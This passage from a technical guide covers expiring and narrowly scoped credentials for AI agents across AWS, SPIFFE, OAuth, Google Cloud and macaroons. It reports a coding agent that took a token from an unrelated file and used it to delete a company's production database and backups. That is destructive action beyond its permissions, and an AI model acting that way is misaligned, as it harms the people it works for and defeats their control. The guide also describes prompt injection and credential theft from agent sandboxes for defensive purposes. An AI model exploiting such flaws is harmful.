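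Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that attackers used AI agents to find such secrets on GitHub and then to act inside the affected organisations. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that from 28 October a single network address was used to sign in to several organisations' accounts with application credentials that still worked. In one case, the attackers took data and further credentials from the victim's cloud storage and Azure Key Vaults (Microsoft's service for storing secrets), and abused the victim's Azure AI services.

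Demir and colleagues found keys on public web pages, and the owners could perhaps hope that nobody else would come across them. That hope is less realistic when agents do the searching, so a secret that expires after a year offers much less protection than it used to.

An intruder used one application credential stolen from ConnectWise, a software company, to get into the accounts of many customers. The credential belonged to ConnectWise's backup service for Microsoft 365. By the evening of 16 October 2026, the security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026). The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (2026) later gave the number as 173. The intruder moved from one organisation to the next within seconds, which Huntress attributed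 to a script with a list of targets.

ConnectWise kept the credential in its own Microsoft account, so customers could not have leaked it and could not replace it. They could disable the application in their own accounts, and Huntress told every organisation that had installed it to do so. IntelFusions also advised them to check for new secrets. An intruder with enough authority can add a secret of its own, which would keep working after ConnectWise had replaced the stolen credential.

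In July 2026, an intruder reached several service credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company revoked and replaced them and began replacing other secrets as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This was sensible because anyone who can issue tokens can keep making new ones after the old ones expire.

### A key that an agent came across

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database that customers of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, depended on. No theft was involved. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and within nine seconds the database and its volume-level backups were gone. The disruption lasted 30 hours. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion the next day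 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway say the data has since been restored.

A summary of Crane's account on bubbles.town explains where the key came from. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would let it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production storage and didn't ask for confirmation. Railway also kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

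The agent therefore used a credential that nobody had given it for this work. Railway couldn't detect this from a bearer token. A key-bound token would have helped only if the agent couldn't access the private key.

Crane blames both vendors. PocketOS was partly responsible too, since a working key was in a file the agent could read, although the person who created the key to manage domains may not have known what else it could do. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The evidence of what the token could do is much stronger, because the deletion succeeded.

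### What expiry and narrower permissions would have changed

Expiring access tokens would have limited the Drift theft only if the thieves had been unable to get new ones. Narrower permissions would have reduced what they could take with each token. Drift collected sales leads, and if its tokens had not covered support cases, the thieves would not have reached what was probably their best source of passwords. They could still have copied many customers' names and email addresses, because a sales tool needs those.

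If the secrets on GitHub had themselves expired 30 days after creation, many of those the attackers found would no longer have worked, though recently created ones still would have. Narrower permissions help with both old and new secrets. If an application can't read a key vault, a thief can't use that application's secret to read it either, so stealing one secret is less likely to lead to the theft of others.

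The ConnectWise backup service's access is harder to narrow, because the service has to read mailboxes to copy them. It needs write access only to restore something, so a customer could in principle grant that for a few hours when a restore is due. A separate credential for each customer would also have helped, provided that ConnectWise didn't store them all together, because a thief who took one would have reached one organisation instead of 173. An expiry date on the shared credential would have helped only if it fell between the theft and the first sign-in, or during the campaign, which reached its targets seconds apart.

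Expiry would have saved PocketOS's database only if the token had expired before the agent found it. A one-hour token made for a domain change probably would have, but an agent that found it within the hour could have deleted the database in nine seconds. If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the deletion at any time, though the agent could still have used the token to remove the company's web domains.

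## Temporary credentials from cloud providers: AWS role sessions

Besides long-term keys like those the Drift thieves searched for, AWS issues credentials that expire automatically. Ana's agent could use these to write its results to the company's cloud storage. Unlike OAuth, this system has no consent page or refresh token. To get a new credential, a program repeats its original request.

### Assuming a role

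A role is a named set of permissions in a company's AWS account, with no password or lasting key of its own. An administrator writes a permissions policy, which lists what the role may do, such as save files in a storage bucket, and a trust policy, which lists who may use it. Using a role is called "assuming" it, and the resulting access is called a role session.

Ana's harness gets a session like this:

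1. The harness sends a request called AssumeRole to the AWS Security Token Service (STS), which is the issuer. The request contains the role's name and a label for the session, such as "ana-invoices". It can also contain a length of time and a session policy, which narrows what the session may do.
2. The harness signs the request with a credential it already has. This may be a user's long-term key or temporary credentials from another role.
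3. STS checks the signature, whether the trust policy covers this caller, and whether the requested length is within the role's limit.
4. STS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, along with an expiry time.
5. For each storage request, the harness computes a signature with the secret access key and sends it with the key ID and the session token.
6. The storage service verifies the signature, checks that the session hasn't expired and that its permissions cover the request, and then accepts or rejects it.

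Like the session key in Kerberos, the secret access key is never sent with a request, so a thief who copies a request from a log can't use it to create new ones. But a thief who can read the harness's memory or files gets all three parts of the credentials, which normally work from any computer.

To renew, the harness goes back to step 1, so the credential it uses in step 2 serves as a refresh token. If that credential is a long-term key in a file, the company still has to protect a long-lived secret. STS checks the trust policy again at each renewal, so an administrator can stop renewals by editing the policy.

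### Session lengths

According to AWS's *AssumeRole* reference page, the shortest session is 15 minutes, and an administrator can set each role's maximum to between one and 12 hours. AWS's *maxSessionDuration* lists the default maximum as one hour.

| | Length |
|---|---|
| Shortest session | 15 minutes |
| Session if the program doesn't ask for a length | 1 hour |
| Role's maximum if the administrator doesn't set one | 1 hour |
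| Highest maximum an administrator can set | 12 hours |
| Longest session when one role assumes another | 1 hour |

STS rejects a request for a session longer than the maximum instead of shortening the session to fit. A harness that requests 12 hours under a six-hour limit therefore gets no credentials. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives different session lengths, from 15 minutes to 36 hours with a default of 12 hours. These match a separate request, GetSessionToken, which a user with a long-term key can make without assuming a role.

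The last row of the table covers role chaining, AWS's term for using one role's credentials to assume a second role. The one-hour cap applies to each session, not the whole chain, so a program can assume the second role again every hour for as long as it can renew the first. If each role's trust policy admits the other, a program could alternate between them indefinitely, because AWS sets no overall end date like the renewal limit Kohl proposed for Kerberos tickets.

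A role can also require a one-time code from a person's authentication device. With one-hour sessions, Ana would have to enter a code for every renewal, and the work would stop soon after she left. If the administrator raises the role's maximum session length to six hours, Ana can enter one code at nine in the morning for a session that lasts until three in the afternoon, and nobody can renew it without her. A thief who copies the credentials at 9:05 then has them for almost six hours, instead of less than one. But a thief who takes over the harness loses access at three, whereas one who takes over a harness that can renew without a code keeps access until somebody notices. The longer session may well be safer for a job with a known end, particularly if the session has very few permissions.

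### One storage folder

The harness can limit a session to very few actions by sending a session policy with its AssumeRole request. This policy is a second list of permissions, and the session may do only what both the role and the policy allow. Adding a permission to the policy that the role lacks therefore has no effect.

Suppose the company has a role for its finance software that can read, save and delete anything in a bucket called "finance". Ana's harness only needs to save files in one folder, "invoices/november", so its session policy allows that. The policy also has a line left over from an older job, which allows saving files in a separate bucket called "backups".

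| Request | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a file in invoices/november | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Delete a file in invoices/november | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Read a file in payroll | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Save a file in the "backups" bucket | No | Yes | Rejected |

A prompt injection in a supplier's email can no longer use this session to reach the payroll files. It can still do some harm in the folder, because permission to save a file in AWS storage includes permission to replace one with the same name, so the agent could overwrite correct results with wrong ones. (The bucket has a policy of its own, too, and if that policy names the session directly, it can add to what the session may do.)

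AWS limits the size of session policies. STS returns the percentage of the limit that a policy uses, and AWS rejects any policy over 100%. A policy that names one folder fits easily, but one that lists thousands of invoices individually probably wouldn't.

The program that requests the session also writes the session policy. An attacker who gains control of a harness that can call AssumeRole can therefore omit the policy and get the role's full permissions. The policy restricts the agent only if the agent can't request the session itself. One way to ensure this is to run the model's code in a sandbox and have the harness request the session from outside, then pass in the narrowed credentials. The sandboxed code can then save invoices but can't renew or widen its access.

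### Credentials that come with the machine

So far the harness has needed a credential to request a credential. AWS avoids this for programs that run on its own computers. A company that rents a virtual machine from AWS can attach a role to it. AWS then supplies temporary credentials for that role at a local address that software on the machine can reach but the rest of the internet can't. AWS's programming libraries read the credentials from this address and fetch new ones before the old ones expire, so the developer doesn't have to store a key or write refresh logic. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, programs that use a role attached to one of AWS's EC2 virtual machines are also exempt from the one-hour cap on chained roles.

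This is an improvement because it removes the kind of key that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file. But the local address gives credentials to any software that can reach it. BeyondTrust, a security company, found that on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, any code inside an agent's virtual machine can read the credentials of the agent's role from such a local service.

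The ability to refresh credentials therefore depends on where code runs, not on which task it performs. If Ana's agent finishes at three and another script starts on the same machine at four, the script gets fresh credentials for the same role, with the role's full permissions. Even if the harness narrowed Ana's session to one folder, code that can reach the local address can ignore that session and read the machine's own credentials.

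How long an attacker can use a role depends more on how long they keep access to the machine than on the session length. Suppose an attacker gets in at 10:20 a.m. and the current credentials expire at 11:00. If the attacker copies the credentials and then loses access to the machine, the copy works for 40 minutes. If the attacker keeps a program running there until 3:00 p.m., it can keep fetching new credentials and use the role for four hours and 40 minutes, plus however long the last credentials remain valid.

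Companies often run many programs under one role, which makes this worse. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Zenity Labs research in which one AgentCore agent's credentials could reach the code, private conversations and stored API keys of every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. AWS has since narrowed the default role. In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent or program its own identity, based on evidence about where it runs. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) presents it as a replacement for shared roles. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) points out that an agent running under a broad role can still reach everything the role can, whatever its identity is called.

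### Exchanging a signed token for a session

A program that runs outside AWS can't use the local address, so companies used to give it a long-term AWS key. Agents make such keys harder to keep secret. Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, notes that an agent fixing a bug may read a settings file that contains the key, which puts the key in the model's context, sends it to the model's provider, and leaves it in the session's logs.

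Workload identity federation replaces the key with a short-lived signed statement from the platform where the program runs. Suppose an automated build job tests and publishes the company's invoicing software every night on another firm's servers, and has to save files in AWS. The build platform signs a token that contains the job's identity, the service the token is for, and an expiry time, usually within minutes. The job sends this token to STS, which verifies the signature with the platform's public key and checks the token's contents against the role's trust policy. If both checks pass, STS returns an ordinary role session, so neither side stores a lasting AWS key for the job.

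The security of the exchange depends on the trust policy, which has to check three parts of the token:

- The issuer, meaning the platform that signed it.
- The audience, meaning the service it is for. Without this check, a service that received a token for its own use could pass it to AWS and obtain the role.
- The subject, meaning the particular job or program.

Administrators can easily make the third check too loose. A public build platform signs tokens for all its customers, so a policy that accepts any token it issues for AWS would let a stranger's job assume the company's role. The subject should identify the company's repository and usually the branch, because without the branch, anyone who can start a job from unreviewed code can get the role's permissions. *Configuring Workload Identity and AWS OIDC Federation*, a setup guide from the access software company Teleport, shows how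 to grant AWS access to one named service.

With federation, the right to renew credentials is tied more closely to the task than it is on a cloud machine, because the platform signs tokens only while the job is running. But the role session can outlast both the job and the token that obtained it. If the job exchanges a five-minute token at 2:05 for a session of the default one hour and finishes at 2:10, the session still works until 3:05. An administrator can shorten the session by having the job request 15 minutes, the minimum AWS allows.

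The token can also carry information about who is acting. On an engineer's laptop, a coding agent normally uses the engineer's own AWS access, so the logs record the agent's actions as the engineer's. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) proposes that the company's login service add a statement to the token saying whether it is for a person or an agent, and which agent session it belongs to. AWS can now copy such statements into its activity log. Several coding agents already label the programs they start; Claude Code, for example, sets a session number that those programs can read. The proposal assumes that agents don't try to hide, which is reasonable when investigating past events, such as the disappearance of a storage bucket. It would be a weak basis for deciding what to permit, because a malicious program could leave the label out.

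### Cutting off sessions already issued

Cancelling an AWS role session works in almost the opposite way to cancelling the self-contained OAuth tokens in Ana's mailbox. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke the credentials once STS has issued them, so they remain valid until they expire. However, AWS evaluates their permissions on every request, so an administrator can remove all their permissions before then.

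AWS records when it created each set of temporary credentials. An administrator can add a rule to the role that denies every request from a session created before a chosen time. The rule doesn't affect requests signed with a long-term key, because AWS attaches a creation time only to requests signed with temporary credentials. The administrator would have to disable the key separately.

Suppose Ana's harness renews its one-hour storage session at 10:36, and at 11:00 her colleague sees something odd and denies all sessions created before then. The agent's session would have run until 11:36, but the storage service now rejects its requests. At 11:01 the harness calls AssumeRole again and receives a new session, which works because it was created after the cut-off. This is the reverse of the mailbox example, where the renewal failed but the current token kept working. AWS's *Revoke IAM role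 temporary security credentials* confirms that the rule doesn't apply to anyone who assumes the role afterwards.

The colleague therefore has to stop the renewals too, and should do so first. If she removes the harness from the trust policy at 11:00 and then denies all sessions created before 11:02, the harness can't get a new session between the two steps. For a role attached to a machine, she would have to detach the role or shut the machine down. If the agent assumed a second role, that role needs its own rule, since a rule on the first role doesn't cover the second role's sessions.

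The rule also affects every other program and person with an older session of the same role. Most programs recover when they next renew their credentials, though users of AWS's command-line tool may have to delete its stored credentials first. AWS also explains how to cut off only particular users' sessions. Giving each agent its own role makes this much simpler, because a colleague who isn't sure what an agent is doing can cut it off without interrupting other work, such as the company's payroll.

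AWS offers outside suppliers temporary access for a period that somebody approves in advance. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, the access ends automatically after that period, and either an administrator or the person who initiated the request can end it sooner. This is closer to the grant Ana would want to give at nine o'clock than a role the agent can assume indefinitely.

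### The Phantom Labs research

On 28 September 2026, BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs research team published two flaws in the software kit that developers use to build agents on AgentCore. Both were in a helper that installs extra software in Code Interpreter, the sandbox where an agent runs code. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the flaws could let an attacker run commands in the sandbox, and that the researchers used the first flaw to read the temporary credentials of the sandbox's role.

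An attacker needed a way to get input to the helper, a vulnerable version of the kit, and a sandbox to which the customer had attached a role. The input could even come from a web page or code repository that the agent was reading. The sandbox stayed isolated from other machines throughout, but the role's credentials were available inside it, and an attacker could use them on any AWS service the role could reach. BeyondTrust added that this activity could look like the application's normal work in AWS's logs.

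AWS fixed the first flaw in April, in version 1.6.1. Smith (2026) reports in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that the researcher, Sergio Garcia, then got around the fix, and that AWS released a second one in July, in version 1.18.1. AWS published a bulletin on each flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) on 17 June and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) on 23 July. AWS told customers to install version 1.18.1 or later and not to pass the helper any package names from an untrusted source or a model.

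Because the credentials were temporary, a stolen copy would have stopped working within hours, even if the customer never learned of the theft. The short lifetime also limits what an attacker can do after the sandbox shuts down, because the attacker can no longer fetch new credentials from it.

It would have given little protection while the attacker could still run commands in the sandbox, because the attacker could have read each new set of credentials as easily as the last. Customers who installed the April fix promptly were still exposed to the second flaw until July. Even the shortest session AWS offers would not have stopped a script from quickly copying customer records, if the role could read them.

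The role's permissions determined how much an attacker could take. BeyondTrust recommended giving a sandbox no role if its code doesn't need AWS, and a narrowly scoped role if it does. The code that adds up Ana's invoices could run in a sandbox with no role, because the harness can save the result to storage afterwards.

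## SPIFFE: short-lived identity documents for running software

AWS credentials work only with AWS. A company that runs programs in two clouds and its own data centre needs another way for those programs to recognise one another. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives each running program a name and a short-lived signed document that proves the name. The program doesn't need a password or key to get its first document, because the issuer checks where and how it is running.

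### Names, trust domains and SVIDs

Suppose Ana's agent has to look up payments in the company's own ledger service. The company gives the harness a SPIFFE ID, a name written like a web address, such as "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent". The first part, "company.example", is the trust domain, which covers all the programs whose documents can be checked against the same root keys. The rest identifies one program within that domain.

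The SPIFFE project advises companies to keep a test system and a live system in separate trust domains. The live system then rejects documents from the test system unless an administrator has configured it to trust them. By contrast, the key that the PocketOS agent found while working in staging could delete live data.

An SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) proves the name. It is a certificate or token that contains one SPIFFE ID and the issuer's signature.

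The certificate uses the X.509 format, which websites also use to prove their identity. It ties the SPIFFE ID to a public key, and the harness holds the matching private key. When the harness connects to the ledger, each side sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This procedure is called mutual TLS (mTLS), and someone who has copied only the certificate can't complete it because they don't have the private key.

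The token is a JSON Web Token and works for anyone who holds it, so SPIFFE advises using certificates whenever possible. The harness still needs a token when a proxy sits between it and the ledger, because the encrypted connection ends at the proxy and the ledger never receives the harness's certificate. SPIFFE is developing a token tied to a key. It would work through a proxy, but someone who copied only the token couldn't use it.

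### Checking the machine, then the program

SPIRE is the SPIFFE project's own software for issuing SVIDs. It has a central server, which is the issuer, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, although it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program on an AWS virtual machine gets its certificate. For Ana's harness, the steps are:

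1. An administrator registers the harness with the server. The entry pairs its SPIFFE ID with conditions that the program must meet, such as running under a certain Linux user and from a certain container image.
2. The helper starts and asks AWS for a signed statement of which virtual machine it is on. It sends this to the server.
3. The server verifies the statement with AWS and gives the helper an SVID of its own. This completes the attestation of the machine.
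4. The helper downloads the entries that apply to its machine, gets the server to sign a certificate for each one, and stores the certificates.
5. The harness starts and asks the helper for its SVID, without presenting any credential.
6. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up facts about it, such as its user and container image. This is the attestation of the program.
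7. If the facts meet all the conditions in the entry, the helper gives the harness the certificate and its private key.

This is one way to avoid the bootstrap paradox that Surapani and colleagues describe. The harness doesn't need an existing credential to get its first one, because AWS confirms the identity of the machine and the operating system confirms the identity of the process. On a machine outside the cloud, the helper can use a key stored in a security chip, or an administrator can give it a single-use secret.

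AWS's local credential address gives a role's credentials to any software that can reach it, whereas SPIRE's helper can distinguish between processes on the same machine, using the conditions the administrator wrote in the entry. If the entry lists only the Linux user, any program running as that user can get the harness's identity, including code written by the model if the harness runs it under the same user.

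### Renewal at half the lifetime

By default, an SVID certificate lasts one hour and an SVID token lasts five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The helper replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

| | Certificate | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Whoever holds the private key | Whoever holds the token |
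| Default lifetime | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| How the program gets the next one | The helper sends it after 30 minutes | The program requests one for a particular service |

If the harness gets a fresh certificate at 9:00, the helper replaces it 11 times before the job ends at 3:00. Only the first replacement, at 9:30, happens before Ana becomes unreachable. The harness needs almost no refresh logic because the helper sends new certificates over a connection that the harness keeps open. Two copies of the harness can receive new certificates at the same time without the collisions that logged Codex users out, because issuing a new certificate doesn't cancel the old one.

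Replacing certificates early protects against outages, because each certificate in use still has at least 30 minutes left if the server goes down. An administrator who wants programs to survive a longer outage can set a target of 24 hours or more, but certificates must last at least 12 hours longer than the target, so a 24-hour target requires certificates that last at least 36 hours.

Renewing early also helps a thief slightly. A thief who copies the current certificate and private key at a random moment can use them for 30 to 60 minutes, or 45 on average. If the helper waited until each certificate expired, the average would be 30 minutes.

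### What the issuer checks, and what it doesn't

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes the issuing of short-lived keys as based on "continuous assessment" of a program and its environment. As part of this assessment, SPIRE's helpers renew their own SVIDs by attesting the machine again, if the attestation method allows it, according to a copy of SPIRE's release notes kept by Safety CLI, a software security company. The notes also mention a check that the calling process is still alive, and SPIRE closes the connection if the check fails. The program must also still have a matching entry on the server.

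These checks establish that the expected software is still running in the expected place. A copy of the harness on an unregistered laptop can't get an SVID, and neither can a program from a different container image that an attacker runs in place of the harness.

As with an OAuth refresh, none of the checks concerns the invoices or Ana. If the harness reads a supplier's email at 10:20 and the email contains a prompt injection, the harness is still the same process, from the same image, under the same user, so it receives its replacement certificate at 10:30 as usual. If the job finishes at 3:00 and the harness stays running in case somebody needs it again, it keeps receiving certificates all night.

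A colleague who wants to stop this can delete the harness's entry. With the default settings, the server and the helper each update their lists every five seconds, so the helper should stop supplying certificates within about ten seconds. Under the SPIFFE specification, a program is supposed to stop using an identity that the helper has withdrawn, but an attacker who controls the program can ignore this. The program's last certificate then works until it expires, up to an hour later, unless the services the program calls check a list of revoked certificates. Removing the agent's permissions at the ledger would be faster, if the ledger checks them on every request.

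An administrator can give the entry an expiry date, but SPIFFE's documentation says that this is for managing data and is "not a security feature", so it can't be relied on to end the agent's access at 3:00. This leaves SPIRE with no dependable equivalent of the renewal limit that Kohl proposed for Kerberos tickets. A person or another program has to remove the entry when the work is done.

A program also needn't request its own SVID. An administrator can authorise a delegate to collect SVIDs for other programs on the machine, which may be useful for a harness that starts many sandboxes. The delegate can then impersonate any of those programs, according to the SPIFFE project. If the delegate supplies the facts about a program, SPIRE doesn't check them. A newer, experimental interface requires the helper to look up the facts.

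### From an identity to a permission

When the harness connects to the ledger, its SVID proves only that the caller is "finance/invoice-agent". The ledger needs a separate rule to let that caller read payments, such as "finance/invoice-agent may read payments but not change them".

Even with that rule, the agent has access in its own name, whoever is giving it instructions. If a sales assistant who isn't allowed to see payments can send the agent a request, the ledger will still return them. To prevent this, each request to the ledger has to identify the person it is for, such as Ana, and the ledger has to check what both that person and the agent are allowed to do.

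OAuth can supply the missing information. Ana consents in her browser, and the harness then proves to the OAuth issuer which application it is, using its SVID instead of a long-lived application secret like the one stolen from ConnectWise. The resulting access token can identify both Ana and the agent.

The SVID and Ana's grant expire separately. If her grant ends at 3:00, the harness can still prove its identity at 3:05, but the OAuth issuer should not issue it another token for her mailbox. The task's end date should therefore be set on the grant. The identity can safely last as long as the program runs if it has no standing permissions of its own.

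### The Internet-Draft on AI agents

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining SPIFFE and OAuth in roughly this way for AI agents. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program like any other, and want to reuse existing standards instead of inventing new ones for AI. At a June meeting about the draft, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman argued that identity has to be solved before anyone can reason about authorization.

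Under the draft, each agent must have exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID. Its credentials should be short-lived and must contain an explicit expiry time. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. These keys are long-lived bearer tokens that don't identify the caller and are hard to replace.

The draft also calls for the issuer to reassess the agent's condition, or "posture", whenever it issues or renews a credential. The evidence might include measurements of the software, the machine's configuration or statements by the operator. The result can affect whether the agent gets a credential, how long it lasts and what it contains. For example, an issuer could give an agent a credential that lasts ten minutes instead of an hour if the agent's machine has missed a security update.

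An operator could presumably also report that Ana's job is closed, so that the issuer refuses the next renewal. But the draft doesn't require any particular evidence, so two companies that follow it may check very different things. It also doesn't cover how to turn a task described in ordinary language into a list of permissions, which is the hardest part of giving Ana's agent only the access it needs.

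If an agent needs more access than it has, the draft lets the OAuth issuer ask the user, for example through a notification on her phone. If she clicks "allow" in the agent's own window, the issuer must still turn that click into a grant that services can verify. This rule is sensible because an attacker who controls the harness could fake the click. Asking the user doesn't help Ana's agent after ten, when nobody answers the phone. According to the draft, the existing notification protocol also fits poorly with approvals needed mid-task.

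Automatic renewal prevents the common failure in which nobody remembers to replace a certificate, but it makes every program dependent on the issuer. With SPIRE's defaults, certificates start to expire half an hour into an issuer outage. The draft's claim that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry is therefore too strong.

The July 2026 version was an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. According to the IETF's notes of a meeting that month, its working group on workload identity, WIMSE, was asked to adopt the draft. Several people supported this, including a participant from OpenAI. One participant opposed it because the draft "conflates definition", and another asked whether agents could be kept separate from workloads. Later in the meeting, a participant doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and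 a secret would count as one. The group has since adopted the draft. The IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues, last updated on 9 September, lists a successor, "draft-ietf-wimse-aims". Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still not a standard.

Participants at the same meeting discussed a situation almost exactly like Ana's, in which an agent needs a user's data and can't contact the user. The speaker wanted to give a particular workload this access without a refresh token. Participants suggested several existing or proposed OAuth methods but didn't settle on an answer, and some thought the question belonged with the OAuth group.

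### Agents that last for months

A company may have hundreds of agents, and the employee who creates one often isn't allowed to set up its access to other services. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) observes that companies then tend to share one credential among all their agents, so the services can't tell which agent did what. The paper is an exploratory draft by an author at Anthropic and doesn't represent Anthropic's position.

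Carleton proposes that the platform hosting the agents vouch for each one. An administrator at the customer configures an outside service's OAuth issuer once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a short statement containing an agent's permanent identifier and properties, such as its team, and the OAuth issuer exchanges the statement for an access token. Carleton writes that "possession of a Property is not itself authorization", so the service decides which permissions go with which properties.

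The OAuth issuer may not provide refresh tokens under this scheme, so the agent needs a new statement from the platform whenever it needs a new access token. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. In the draft's example, a statement lasts five minutes. If access tokens last an hour, an agent that got its last statement just before retirement could exchange it almost five minutes later and keep access for about 65 minutes after retirement.

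The platform therefore decides whether an agent's access continues, and it can detect that a task has ended more easily than a distant mail server can. But a platform that never retires idle agents will keep signing for them. The draft covers only agents that act in their own name, so it wouldn't give Ana's agent access to her mailbox.

### Google Cloud's Agent Identity

Google Cloud offers SPIFFE identities for AI agents through its Agent Identity service. When a developer deploys an agent on a supported Google service, Google gives the agent a SPIFFE ID and an X.509 certificate. The certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google replaces it automatically. Other programs don't share the identity by default, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it.

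An administrator then grants permissions to the agent's ID. If Ana's agent ran there and had to save results in Google's storage, the steps would be:

1. The agent requests an access token for Google's services.
2. Google returns a token bound to the agent's certificate.
3. The agent connects to the storage service over mTLS, proving that it holds the certificate's private key, and sends the token.
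4. The storage service accepts the request only if the token belongs with that certificate and the administrator has given the agent permission to save files there.

For services outside Google, the agent gets API keys or OAuth tokens from a separate credential store, which it contacts using its SPIFFE ID.

Google builds the ID from the identifier of the resource that hosts the agent. If a developer deletes an agent and deploys an identical one with the same name, the new agent gets a new ID and none of the old one's permissions. The old permissions stay in the company's access rules, inactive, until somebody removes them. The administrator has to grant everything again, but this is safer than using a reusable name. With a name like "finance/invoice-agent", a new program registered under it next year would inherit any permissions the old one still had in the ledger.

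The certificate's 24-hour lifetime is much longer than SPIRE's one-hour default. A thief who copies the certificate and its private key just after a renewal could use them for almost a day. The access token alone should be useless to a thief because of the binding.

### Why a copied token fails

In the usual form of certificate binding, the issuer puts a hash of the agent's certificate into the access token. When the agent connects, the service hashes the certificate used for the connection and compares the two hashes. If a thief finds the token in a log file and connects with a different certificate, the hashes don't match. The thief could also copy the agent's certificate, which isn't secret, but can't complete the connection without the private key.

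This works only if the connection runs directly from the agent to the service that checks the token. When an agent's requests pass through Google's Agent Gateway, the mTLS connection ends there, so the agent also uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). For each request, the agent signs a proof that contains the request's address and method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. The service checks that the proof's key matches this fingerprint, that the signature is valid, and that the proof is recent and matches the request.

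A thief who copies only the token can't sign a proof for a new request, but one who also copies a proof might be able to resend the original request before the proof expires. The service can prevent this by remembering the identifiers of recent proofs and rejecting repeats. Kasselman and colleagues warn of this risk for signed proofs in general, and recommend short lifetimes and limits on which service will accept each proof.

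### Why binding doesn't stop misuse from inside

Google Cloud says its default policy prevents replay of bound tokens "outside their trusted runtime environment", but an attacker inside that environment doesn't need to replay a token. If a prompt injection persuades Ana's agent to overwrite the November results, the harness sends the request with the right token and key, and the storage service saves the file.

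Code that can read the harness's memory may also be able to copy the private key and use it from another computer until the certificate expires. SPIRE's helper gives the key to the program unencrypted, so the program has to protect it. SPIFFE relies on the company to separate its programs well enough that one can't steal another's credentials. A security chip can prevent the attacker from copying the key, but code running as the harness can still use the chip to sign requests. It can keep doing this and receiving new certificates until somebody stops the program or removes its identity.

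Google lets an administrator limit what such an attacker can reach by setting a boundary on the resources an agent can access. The boundary applies regardless of the agent's other permissions. If it excludes the payroll files, the hijacked harness can't read them, even if somebody has granted the agent access by mistake.

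## Macaroons: tokens whose holder can add an earlier expiry

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow or make expire sooner without contacting anybody. With OAuth, AWS and SPIFFE, a program has to request a narrower or shorter-lived credential from the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design as an improvement on cookies, the tokens that keep people logged in to websites. The holder narrows a macaroon by adding a caveat, a condition that must hold for a service to accept the token. Ana's first agent could give the second agent a copy of its mailbox token with caveats that limit the copy to reading mail until 12:15.

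### How the chain works

A keyed hash, H(key, message), turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can recover the key from the string, or produce the string for a new message without the key.

Suppose Ana's mail server issues macaroons. At 9:00 it chooses a secret root key, K, and an identifier, "m-4821", which lets it find K later. It hashes the identifier, using K as the key, to get the first signature, S0. Whoever adds a caveat hashes the caveat, using the previous signature as the key, and the result becomes the new signature.

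| Text | Signature | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|
| m-4821 | S0 = H(K, "m-4821") | Mail server |
| time < 18:00 | S1 = H(S0, "time < 18:00") | Mail server |
| operation = read | S2 = H(S1, "operation = read") | First agent's harness |
| time < 12:15 | S3 = H(S2, "time < 12:15") | First agent's harness |

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable text, and only the latest signature. So the first agent's harness starts with signature S1, and the second agent receives S3.

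The second agent can add another caveat, using S3 as the key for the next hash. It can't remove "time < 12:15" without presenting S2, which it never received and can't work out from S3. It can't change the caveat to "time < 14:00" either, because computing the signature for that text also requires S2.

When the second agent sends a request, the mail server does the following:

1. It uses the identifier to find K.
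2. It recomputes S0, S1, S2 and S3 from K and the text in the token.
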